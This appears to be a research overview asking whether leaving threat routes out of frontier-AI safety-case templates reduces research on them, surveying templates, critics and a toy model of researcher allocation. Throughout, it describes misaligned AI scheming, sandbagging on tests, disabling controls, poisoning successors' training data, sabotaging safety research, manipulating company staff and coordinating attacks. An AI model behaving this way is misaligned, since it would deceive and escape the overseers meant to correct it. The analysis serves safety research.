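# Does leaving a threat out of AI safety-case templates reduce research on it?

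## What safety-case templates are and which threats they cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries in which a failure can kill people. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, the railways and the makers of self-driving cars have since followed. Safety cases are attractive because they are flexible. A manufacturer can choose its own design if it shows that the result is safe, instead of having to include the design features listed in a rulebook.

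Since 2024, researchers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One of their concerns is misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced a programme of such work in 2024. AISI conceded that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those that existed then, and proposed to start with sketches. A sketch, or template, is a published outline of a safety case that states its claims but lacks some of the evidence.

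A threat route is a specific chain of events by which an AI system could cause severe harm. Each safety-case template covers some threat routes and omits others. People disagree about whether the omitted routes also lose researchers and money, and much of that disagreement depends on what exactly the templates contain.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard the system has to meet. The argument is the hierarchy of claims that together show the system meets it. The evidence supports the lowest claims and includes test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer ran its checks. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and with which safeguards.

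In their example, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and it allows for one year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software. Once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, and a list of good procedures the developer followed is not enough.

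Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one argument out in full, for the danger that a model helps people to mount cyberattacks. They left numbers out of the objective, because they thought a numerical threshold would suggest a precision that current tests cannot deliver. Here is a single branch of their tree, from the top claim to the test result:

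1. The system poses no unacceptable risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
3. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks.
4. It cannot lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
5. It performs below the apprentice threshold on two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
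6. In an automated test under human supervision, it scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

From line 1 to line 4, Goemans and colleagues split a claim into parts, and each split needs a side-claim that the parts add up to the whole. From line 4 down, they replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test, which needs a side-claim that the test is a fair stand-in. They also take a shortcut at line 4 by having the developer test only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

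The template also records "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite its evidence. One is that some attack methods are state secrets, so a developer may not know about them. Another is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the system does badly on. The system might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), although the paper describes this as very unlikely for the models of 2024.

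### Four types of argument

The cyber template rests on the simplest thing a developer can claim, that the system is not capable of the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had earlier sorted the possible arguments into four types, and several later templates use their scheme:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
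- **Control:** the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI improves. An inability argument is the easiest to make but the first to fail, because it no longer holds once the system can do the dangerous thing.

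How the types fit together is clearest in the case of scheming, a misaligned system's deliberate concealment of its aims from the people who oversee it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the probability of disaster as a product of three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

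A developer who can show that any one factor is close to zero has a safety case. Inability arguments can address the first factor, by showing that the system knows too little about its own situation to plan covertly, or the last, by showing that it cannot do serious damage even if it schemes. Control arguments also address the last factor. Trustworthiness arguments address the middle one, but Balesni and colleagues gave them only a supporting role because they judged the science of alignment too immature to be the main basis for a safety case. So even within a route that a template covers, some kinds of research contribute more to the safety case than others.

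### The templates published from 2024 to 2026

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, and the next group of papers appeared that November. It included the cyber and scheming papers and Grosse (2024), *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, from the AI company Anthropic. ASL-4 is a tier in Anthropic's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Grosse outlined three arguments for ruling out sabotage by an AI system and admitted that none of them fully succeeds.

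In 2025, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety case on a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the manipulation of a company's own staff.

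*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) presents a library of reusable patterns for AI systems in general. Feakins and colleagues (2026), who come from safety engineering, criticise the earlier templates and add a short example of their own. The example covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

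The table gives the main templates, not every one.

| Date | Authors | Threat route | Argument type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Clymer and colleagues | Any catastrophe, through misuse or through AI systems acting on their own | All four |
| Oct 2024 | Buhl, Sett and colleagues | Catastrophe through dangerous capabilities (illustration only) | Inability |
| Nov 2024 | Goemans and colleagues | Help with cyberattacks | Inability |
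| Nov 2024 | Balesni and colleagues | Scheming | Inability and control, with trustworthiness in support |
| Nov 2024 | Grosse | Sabotage by the AI system | Control in one sketch; the others use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and incentives |
| Jan 2025 | Korbak, Clymer and colleagues | Harm by a system that may work against its overseers | Control |
| May 2025 | Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | Sabotage of research by an AI agent inside an AI company | Trustworthiness |
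| May 2025 | Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | Misuse by people | Control, in the form of safeguards |
| Jul 2025 | Dassanayake and colleagues | Manipulation of company staff by a misaligned system | Inability, control and trustworthiness |
| Jan 2026 | *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | No single route | Uses its own classification |
| Mar 2026 | Feakins and colleagues | Deceptive alignment; CBRN weapons | Controls at every stage from development to use |

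These eleven documents come from a small group of authors. At least five have an author from AISI, and Clymer, Korbak, Buhl, Hilton and Irving each co-wrote more than one. If this group overlooks a threat, it could be missing from most of the table without anyone having decided to leave it out.

On misalignment, the rows mostly describe one developer's system that has aims of its own and works against that developer, often from inside the company. Balesni and colleagues list seven scenarios, four of which take place while the developer is testing the system or using it for its own research: gaming the tests, disabling controls, poisoning a successor's training data, and sabotaging safety research. The other three are influence over people, CBRN terrorism, and sabotage of military infrastructure. The list covers a fairly broad range of ways a single scheming system could do harm, but much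 less of the harm that needs no scheming or that no single system causes.

Threat routes can also appear outside templates, in assessments of actual models. Anthropic has published one such assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call it a risk report because they do not argue that the risk falls below a set level, though the summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, uses the older name, "safety case", for the same document.

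### Three ways for a route to be absent

Safety-case papers often exclude threats explicitly when they define their scope. Goemans and colleagues mark loss of control as out of scope in their diagram, where it appears next to cyber risk. Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse, along with misalignment too mild to threaten a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues also cover only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

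Feakins and colleagues think this last restriction is hard to defend. It excludes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though sycophancy can reinforce bias or cause psychological harm. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who is supposed to decide. They also object that most AI templates focus on the moment of release, whereas engineers expect a safety case to cover a system from design to retirement. A developer's choice of training method can then go unexamined even when it caused the problem.

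A route can also go unanalysed because it falls under a residual claim, the claim that everything not analysed separately adds little risk. The cyber template has no claim under that name, but some of its side-claims serve the same purpose. One states that the list of risk domains is adequate, meaning that no major domain is missing and that risks which are acceptable one by one do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessors for this claim. Two side-claims further down are assumed without evidence. They state that the authors have identified every relevant aspect of the test exercises and every key reason why a system might underperform.

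Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of cyberattack more carefully. Nobody can list such attacks in advance, so the claim about them rests on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects even this claim to its evidence. Goemans and colleagues themselves call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

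A residual claim may affect research effort more than an open exclusion does, because a route that falls under a residual claim looks as if the argument has already dealt with it. Readers who see that loss of control is out of scope can tell that someone else needs to deal with it.

Finally, a template may never mention the threat. This kind of absence is the hardest to establish, because the threat may appear under another name or in a back section of an older paper.

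### Misalignment routes with little or no coverage

Clymer and colleagues describe misalignment that spreads from one AI system to another during use, but none of the later templates focuses on it. In what they call "rapid memetic value drift", ideas pass between AI systems and lead them to stop obeying people. They say jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) can also spread from system to system, like a computer virus. They add that both threats are worst when infected systems show no sign of it for a long time. Their suggested defences include monitoring what the systems send each other and quarantining the ones that misbehave.

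Balesni and colleagues partly cover this route, because their definition of scheming includes scheming that first emerges after release. In a footnote, however, they expect the most worrying kind to involve stable goals, probably stored in the model's weights. They reason that less consistent scheming would stay within particular deployments and be easier to deal with. That is much less reassuring if misaligned aims can spread between deployments. The literature therefore discusses this route in short passages, but the route has no template of its own.

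The threat from groups of AI agents has a similar history. Clymer and colleagues spend several pages on it. Many systems might attack at the same moment, before the developer can respond to the first attempt. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop work. A large group might also pool its knowledge to design a weapon that no member could design alone. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this threat is hard to address in a safety case, because training a thousand systems to seize a mock company together would be much harder than training one system to attempt something dangerous and seeing how far it gets.

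The debate-based sketch covers the corresponding danger, covert coordination between two copies of one system, under a side-claim that combining the copies adds no risk. None of the templates in the table has groups of agents as its main threat. Even the framework by Clymer and colleagues deals with systems deployed by one developer, so it is poorly suited to problems between rival companies' agents.

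No template in the table treats gradual loss of human influence as a threat route. In this scenario, people and institutions hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they can no longer steer the outcome, even if no system ever rebels. The closest match is a remark by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues that a separate argument should address how overreliance on AI degrades human performance. Buhl, Sett and colleagues define catastrophe to include serious disruption of the social and political order, which could include this route, but the dangers they discuss are cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape control.

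The format of safety cases may partly explain this omission. A safety case covers a particular system in a particular setting, and Clymer and colleagues add a fixed period of use. They also count a catastrophe as caused by AI only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the developer's systems. A loss of human influence that builds up over many years, through the products of many companies, might not count as caused by any one developer's systems.

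Manipulation of staff had little coverage in safety-case templates until 2025. Balesni and colleagues included it as one of seven scenarios, and the debate-based sketch left persuasion to a separate argument. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote a template for manipulation.

### Omitted and neglected

An omitted route is one that a template excludes, folds into a catch-all claim or does not mention. A neglected route is one that gets little research for the risk people think it poses, whether or not any template omits it. Omission and neglect often occur together, but a template can also omit a route that isn't neglected or cover one that is.

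The November 2024 cyber template left loss of control out of scope. Several AISI staff co-wrote it, and that same year AISI was planning a series of projects on loss of control. Research can also be neglected on a threat that a template covers. Scheming has its own long template, but Balesni and colleagues write that the template's assumptions depend on progress in "multiple neglected research problems". Dassanayake and colleagues called manipulation by misaligned AI neglected in the paper that gave it a safety-case framework.

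A threat can be missing from one safety-case template and central to another. Whether it is neglected depends partly on how dangerous it is judged to be, so two people who agree on how many researchers study gradual loss of influence may still disagree about whether it is neglected. A list of omitted threats that few people study does not show that omission reduced research on them, unless there is also some reason to think that more people would have studied them if the templates had included them.

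One view is that leaving a threat out of the templates reduces research on it, because the research supports no claim that a developer has to defend, so money, evaluations and staff go elsewhere. Another is that templates only reflect the state of research when they were written. A third is that writing a template exposes gaps in the argument and draws researchers in to fill them.

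## The view that omission reduces research

Suppose a company has to show that its model is safe before releasing it, and that it follows a published template to do so. The company will want evidence for the claims in that template, and it has much less use for evidence about anything else. According to the view that omission reduces research, this preference spreads from the company to evaluators, funders and people choosing what to work on:

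1. A developer has to defend a fixed list of claims.
2. Research that supports a listed claim earns credit, because it helps the developer defend that claim. Research on an omitted route earns none.
3. Evaluators, who design and run tests of AI models, build the tests that developers ask for.
4. Funders and new researchers go where tests, data and colleagues already exist.
5. When someone writes the next template, the omitted route has no evidence to offer, so the author leaves it out again.

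The argument is strong because it describes a feedback loop. An author might leave a threat out of one template for convenience, and it could then stay out for years without anyone judging it to be minor. However, the critics who come closest to this argument never make it explicitly, so each step needs its own evidence.

### How much of the chain has evidence behind it

Companies do work from lists of risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that many companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities, concentrate on what a model can do (such as help with CBRN weapons) and on tendencies such as sandbagging. The frameworks are less systematic about where people use the model and what access they give it. However, these lists come from company policy, and a company could work through its own list without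 using a safety-case template. Listing a threat also matters much less if the company would release the model regardless of the safety case's conclusion.

Almost by definition, evidence earns credit in a safety case by supporting a listed claim, since a finding that supports none of the claims has no place in the argument. Ziosi and colleagues write that companies use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards, and that the results can lead them to restrict access or delay a release. They add that such thresholds suit some risks badly, such as risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them. Gradual loss of human influence seems to have the same problem, since a researcher could do excellent work on it and still have no test score to compare with a threshold.

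The next two steps are mostly inference. We can't tell why evaluators built tests from how companies use them. Someone may write a hacking test because a developer asked for it, or because they worry about cyberattacks. The best evidence about funders is AISI's safety-case programme. Feakins and colleagues report that its staff built directly on the types of argument from Clymer and colleagues. This shows that a public body assigned people to work on safety cases, but not that those people would otherwise have studied an omitted route, or that any funder has rejected a proposal because its subject was missing from a template.

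There is better evidence that threats pass from one document to the next. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. A six-person team led by the safety researcher Stephen Barrett reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. They say they chose scheming as the threat because DeepMind's safety case and the review of it already existed.

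The top claim in Barrett and colleagues' draft allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. They allotted half of this, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice, and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. They developed only the scheming branch and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project, so three quarters of the permitted risk sat in branches they did not work on. These allotments were not estimates of how dangerous each branch is, and the team should not be blamed for its narrow scope, since the project's purpose was to try out a method. But the team did pick its threat because a safety case on that threat was available, much as the chain predicts.

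Two other papers also drew on existing sketches. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to their causes. He applied it to the scenario in the control sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company. All six losses on his list are losses to that company, and he followed up only one, the loss of its intellectual property. He notes that a full analysis could include losses to others, such as damage to national security. Feakins and colleagues criticize the AI templates, but they also used existing sketches for their own example.

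These researchers were all studying safety-case methods, so they needed safety cases to study. Their choices show how a threat gets from one safety argument into another, but provide little evidence about researchers who study a threat because they think it is dangerous.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a field has 18 researchers and three equally risky threat routes. If n researchers work on a route, their work is worth w × √n to whoever assigns them, where w measures how much people value results on that route. Because of the square root, each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

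At the best split, moving a researcher from one route to another gains nothing. An extra researcher adds about w / (2√n), so this quantity has to be equal on all three routes. √n is therefore proportional to w, and n to w².

With w = 1 everywhere, each route gets 6 researchers. Now suppose a template lists two of the routes, and the credit raises their weight to 1.5. The squares are 2.25, 2.25 and 1, which add up to 5.5. The omitted route gets 18 × 1 / 5.5, or about 3.3 researchers, and each listed route gets about 7.4. Other weights give other results:

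| Weight of each listed route | Researchers on each listed route | Researchers on the omitted route |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The omitted route is as dangerous as before in every row. It loses researchers only because results on the other two routes have become more useful to a developer.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the credit. With a bonus of 10%, the omitted route loses less than one researcher, and with a bonus of 100% it loses four. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it could be close to zero if researchers mostly follow their own judgement of what is dangerous.

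At a weight of 1.5, output on the omitted route falls by about 26%. But if we value all three routes equally again, total output falls by only about 1.5%, because the listed routes together gain nearly as much as the omitted one loses. The total loss is small because the square root makes the first few researchers on any route very productive. If a route needed five people before it produced anything useful, a drop to 3.3 would end useful work on it.

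The example also holds the number of researchers fixed. At a weight of 1.5, the omitted route gets two elevenths of the field, so it would still have 6 people if the field grew from 18 to 33. If templates attract newcomers to AI safety, an omitted route could lose much of its share without losing any researchers. The claim that omission reduces research can therefore mean that the route gets a smaller share of researchers or that fewer people work on it, and the first is more plausible.

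### Why an omission can go unseen

The chain would break if someone noticed the missing route and objected. Safety engineers follow a routine that makes this more likely. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety management always begins with defining the system and where it will operate, and identifying its hazards, the potential sources of harm. Engineers then assess and reduce the risk from each hazard and present the results in the safety case. They can also keep a log of hazards that still need attention, which makes it easier to see what nobody has dealt with.

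With many AI templates, by contrast, the author first chooses a type of argument, such as inability, and then looks for the evidence to complete it. Once every claim has evidence, the argument looks finished, even if the author never considered some route to harm, because the template doesn't show that anything is missing.

In its safety case, for example, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and how people oversee it. DeepMind then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that DeepMind had not shown that every route to harm requires these two abilities. They point out that in ordinary safety engineering, people list the hazards and routes to harm first and often divide the argument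 by hazard and route.

Barrett's earlier team looked for ways to cause severe harm without much stealth, and its review of DeepMind's safety case gives two historical examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, which undermines DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents and nobody was trying to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion.

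The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind meant to cover harm from mistakes, or harm from a scheming model combined with human misuse. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. DeepMind had described two other kinds of risk elsewhere, from mistakes and from interactions among many AI agents, so ignorance cannot explain why the framework omits them. A reader who saw only the safety case would have had trouble noticing the gap. The review team took about four person-months to examine this one document.

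Mylius thinks the problem is general. Some companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but he found no company that describes a systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be very certain that a safety case includes every significant risk.

The contrast with safety engineering is less sharp than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues place their four types of argument in a framework modelled on a traditional engineering method that works through the ways a system can fail. The cyber template names risk domains before it makes any argument about what the model cannot do. At least one company has also moved away from starting with types of argument. Bowman says Anthropic had expected to build its first misalignment assessment from three largely independent arguments, one of them about capability, but came to see that plan as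 not very workable.

Listing hazards first does not guarantee a complete list. Barrett and colleagues analysed routes to harm for RobotCorp, then compared their draft with British government guidance on malicious employees. They found they had not considered that the AI agent might influence the company's staff or make a malicious employee more skilled. They had also set aside the possibility that it would help an outsider get into the company's systems, because a separate safety case would deal with misuse. They write that in a real project this might point to a failure in choosing which routes to focus on.

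Ziosi and colleagues relay a related warning that published lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is currently unclear which hazards belong on the list for a frontier AI system. Starting from hazards gives people a better chance of spotting an omission, but someone still has to think of the threat.

The engineering critics therefore give good support to the claim that a safety case can hide an omission, but they do not say that researchers then avoid the omitted route. Feakins and colleagues worry about the quality of the resulting safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues worry about whether decision-makers understand the systems they approve.

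### Greenblatt and Shlegeris on research incentives

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case puts employees in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks the company would very likely carry on even if they failed to show this, and would want the document to make it look as good as possible. He therefore expects employees to become less likely to look for evidence of risk, though he allows that companies may suppress such evidence either way. He prefers a risk report, which sets out the strongest arguments for and against risk and states where the evidence cannot rule a risk out.

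Greenblatt's claim is about how researchers treat evidence once they are working on a safety case, and is not directly about which threats they choose to study. One can easily extend it to that choice, since someone whose job is to defend a model has little reason to bring up a route that nobody has asked about, but Greenblatt does not make this argument.

One reply is that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that asking only for a risk report lets them proceed without a good reason to think their model is safe. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that a focus on safety cases will produce bad ones, and that pointing out how bad they are won't be enough to trigger strong action. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubts that the label matters much, because writers who would keep quiet about extreme dangers in a safety case would probably do the same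 in a risk report. Risk reports can omit threats too, a complaint Alex Mallen has made about Anthropic's.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism describes an old problem that safety engineers call "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise used to rubber-stamp a decision. They blame how AI researchers have approached safety cases, not the idea itself. If they are right, companies could weaken the incentive that worries Greenblatt without giving up safety cases, through better practice such as gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

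Greenblatt's second worry is closer to the claim about omission. He suspects that some people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results looked good, but would not change anyone's actions if the results showed danger. If so, credit is already drawing effort towards particular tests, even where they do little to make anyone safer. That would support the middle of the chain, but Greenblatt offers it only as a worry and does not count such tests or the people building them.

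The same point also makes omission look less harmful. If a company would ignore a bad result on a listed route, then the tests lost by omitting a route may be ones whose results nobody would have acted on.

Greenblatt also gives a reason for dividing effort unequally. He expects scheming to be considerably harder to rule out with high confidence than other sources of misalignment, at least for AI that outperforms top human experts. Researchers might work more on scheming because of this difficulty, and the templates might focus on it for the same reason.

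Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, makes the broadest complaint. He thinks AI safety researchers spend far too much effort on safety cases and other high-assurance strategies, given how unlikely companies are to adopt them. These strategies are expensive attempts to show that risk is very low. He attributes the misplaced effort to what people feel able to say. Company staff do not want to make their employers look reckless by admitting how little delay they would accept. Outsiders avoid talking about cheap safety measures because they fear making low standards seem normal.

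In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris describes a situation he would like researchers to plan for, in which about ten people at an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, while the company as a whole says it cares about AI risk but does little about it. A full safety case isn't achievable there, so those ten people need measures that are undemanding enough for the company to tolerate.

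If Shlegeris is right, social pressure can pull research away from where it would do the most good, and the claim that omission reduces research depends on something like that. But he sorts research by how much a safety measure costs, while the claim about omission concerns which threats get studied. The threat that most concerns him in the ten-person scenario is scheming, which has more templates than almost any other kind of misalignment. On his account, a threat can be in all the templates and still get too little of the research that a reluctant company would use.

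## The view that templates follow research, and how to tell the two apart

On the view that templates follow research, the threats in a template are the ones that researchers knew how to study when somebody wrote it. Nobody can put a claim into a safety case without some idea of what evidence would support it. Hacking exercises can support a claim about hacking, and they already existed when Goemans and colleagues wrote the cyber template. There is no comparable test for the claim that people are not slowly losing influence to AI, so an author who included it would have had no evidence to offer. On this view, the omitted threats were already short of research and still would be if nobody had ever written a template.

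This explanation requires fewer assumptions than the five-step chain from templates to funders. It requires only that authors prefer claims they can support and that something makes certain threats harder to study than others.

### Where the early templates got their claims

Buhl and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on frontier AI that developers base their first safety cases on the "arguments implicit in existing safety frameworks". The main claim would be that the system stays below the capability thresholds in the company's framework. Companies were arguably already making this kind of argument, called an inability argument, in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A safety case would mostly add the missing justification, such as why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

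Buhl and colleagues had noticed the risks they left out and did not judge them to be small. They write in a footnote that capabilities are far from the only risk factor, and that safety cases may also need arguments about system failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. They concentrated on capabilities, and limited the paper to catastrophic risks, because the companies' frameworks did. They left open how a safety case should deal with systemic risks, which are less closely tied to what any one model can do.

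They also link each type of argument to the methods available for it. Developers could already support inability arguments with capability tests, expert surveys and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for control, trustworthiness or deference arguments, and expected early safety cases to rely on inability.

This is good evidence that the templates here follow company policy, but it doesn't show that they follow research. Four companies had published safety frameworks by then, and they may have picked their threats for reasons unrelated to the state of research, such as what governments were asking about. We would also expect templates to copy from frameworks if leaving a threat out reduces research on it, since that argument depends on threats being copied from one document to the next.

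The debate-based sketch is a clearer example of research coming before a template. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018, and Irving co-wrote the safety case sketch built on it seven years later. However, much of the evidence the sketch calls for did not exist when it came out, so templates can include claims that researchers do not yet know how to show. To include such a claim, an author needs a research programme that could one day produce the evidence. Debate had one, but gradual loss of human influence had nothing as well developed.

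### Wentworth on easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) offers a reason, unrelated to templates, why some threats lack a research programme. He thinks most of the field works on problems because they are easy, whether or not a solution would help humanity survive. He calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

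His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily measure how much his work reduces the risk from AI, so they keep funding him. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up on easy problems without anyone deciding that those problems matter more.

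Wentworth adds that people "flinch away" from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, sees the central difficulty, finds no way to start on it, and turns back to something easier before she has really thought about it. She justifies this afterwards, for instance by saying that the easier version will still be useful progress.

He also describes an imaginary chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. The executive talks to two safety thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one whose theory can be stretched to allow racing. The story resembles the argument about omission, because in both a company's needs decide which ideas do well. But the company in the story doesn't have to write a safety case or defend a list of threats.

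Wentworth's post described several years of drift in December 2024, nine months after the first template. If he is right about the drift, templates cannot have started it.

He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He is also writing about technical problems in alignment, not threat routes. Extending his account to threat routes seems reasonable, because someone who studies gradual loss of human influence will probably be in Alice's position, with little to show after six months.

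The post drew many objections. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". If two problems are equally serious and researchers can make progress on only one, it makes sense to work on that one. One commenter added that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, for instance, wrote a 27-point list of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another theorist. A researcher who refuses easy problems may therefore spend years on an irrelevant or hopeless one, and the commenter guesses that this has been as big a problem as streetlighting.

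Another objection is to Wentworth's account of who enters the field. He blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs and wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. A commenter with figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that about half of those it accepts are working professionals. These figures undermine his account of recruitment more than that of selection, since funders can reward quick results from professionals too.

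Some replies support the selection explanation. One researcher reported pursuing papers for longer than was sensible because short-term grants required visible progress. Another commenter pointed out that people seldom publish their failures, so newcomers hear mostly about problems where others succeeded. These are anecdotes, but they describe a pressure towards quick results that would exist even without safety cases.

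### Two causes with the same headcount

The example with 18 researchers shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. The best split in that example gave each route researchers in proportion to the square of its weight w. Now suppose that no template exists, but the third route is harder to study, so the same number of people produce half as much. Its weight is 0.5, and the others each have a weight of 1. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so the third route gets 18 × 0.25 / 2.25 = 2 researchers.

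An omitted route also ended up with 2 researchers when it was as easy as the others and credit doubled their weight. The results match because only the ratio of the weights matters. If each of the other routes has r times the weight of the third, the third gets

18 / (1 + 2r²)

researchers. Doubling the difficulty and doubling the credit both make r equal to 2. Someone who counts researchers will find 2 people either way.

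Both causes can also operate at once. If the third route has a weight of 0.5 and credit raises the others' weights to 1.5, r is 3 and the third route gets 18 / 19, or about 1 researcher.

| Third route | Weight of each other route | Researchers on each other route | Researchers on the third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy as the others (w = 1) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| As easy as the others (w = 1) | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
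| Harder (w = 0.5) | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Harder (w = 0.5) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.9 |

There is no single right way to divide the loss of researchers between credit and difficulty. If we start with a hard route, credit accounts for a loss of about 1 researcher. If we start with an easy one, credit accounts for a loss of 2.7, and difficulty then accounts for another 2.3.

The example also suggests why someone might not mind leaving out a hard route. If all three routes are equally dangerous, the best split puts 2 researchers on the hard one, and the credit lowers the total value of the research by only about 0.6%. But this assumes that difficulty is fixed, when the first people on a problem often make it easier for everyone after them by building tests or collecting data. Losing one of the two researchers could therefore keep the route hard for years.

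### What would tell the explanations apart

Since a headcount at one date can't separate the two causes, the useful evidence is about changes over time and differences between groups.

| Question | If omission reduces research | If templates follow research |
|---|---|---|
| Was the route neglected before any template existed? | Possibly, but it lost ground to similar routes afterwards | Yes, and its share changed little afterwards |
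| What happens when a company adds or drops the route? | Research rises or falls afterwards | Research had already risen or fallen |
| Who neglects the route? | Mainly companies that need a safety case | Funders that need no safety case neglect it about as much |
| Which research is missing? | Mainly evaluations that a company could cite | Basic research too, because nobody knows what to test |

The answer to the timing question depends on the starting date. OpenAI published a safety framework in 2023, before any of the templates, and research on the threats in it could have earned credit from then on. Anyone who starts counting in 2024 might mistake an early effect of the frameworks for long-standing neglect. Declines are also hard to interpret when few people work on a route, because if there are only two, research seems to collapse when one of them changes jobs.

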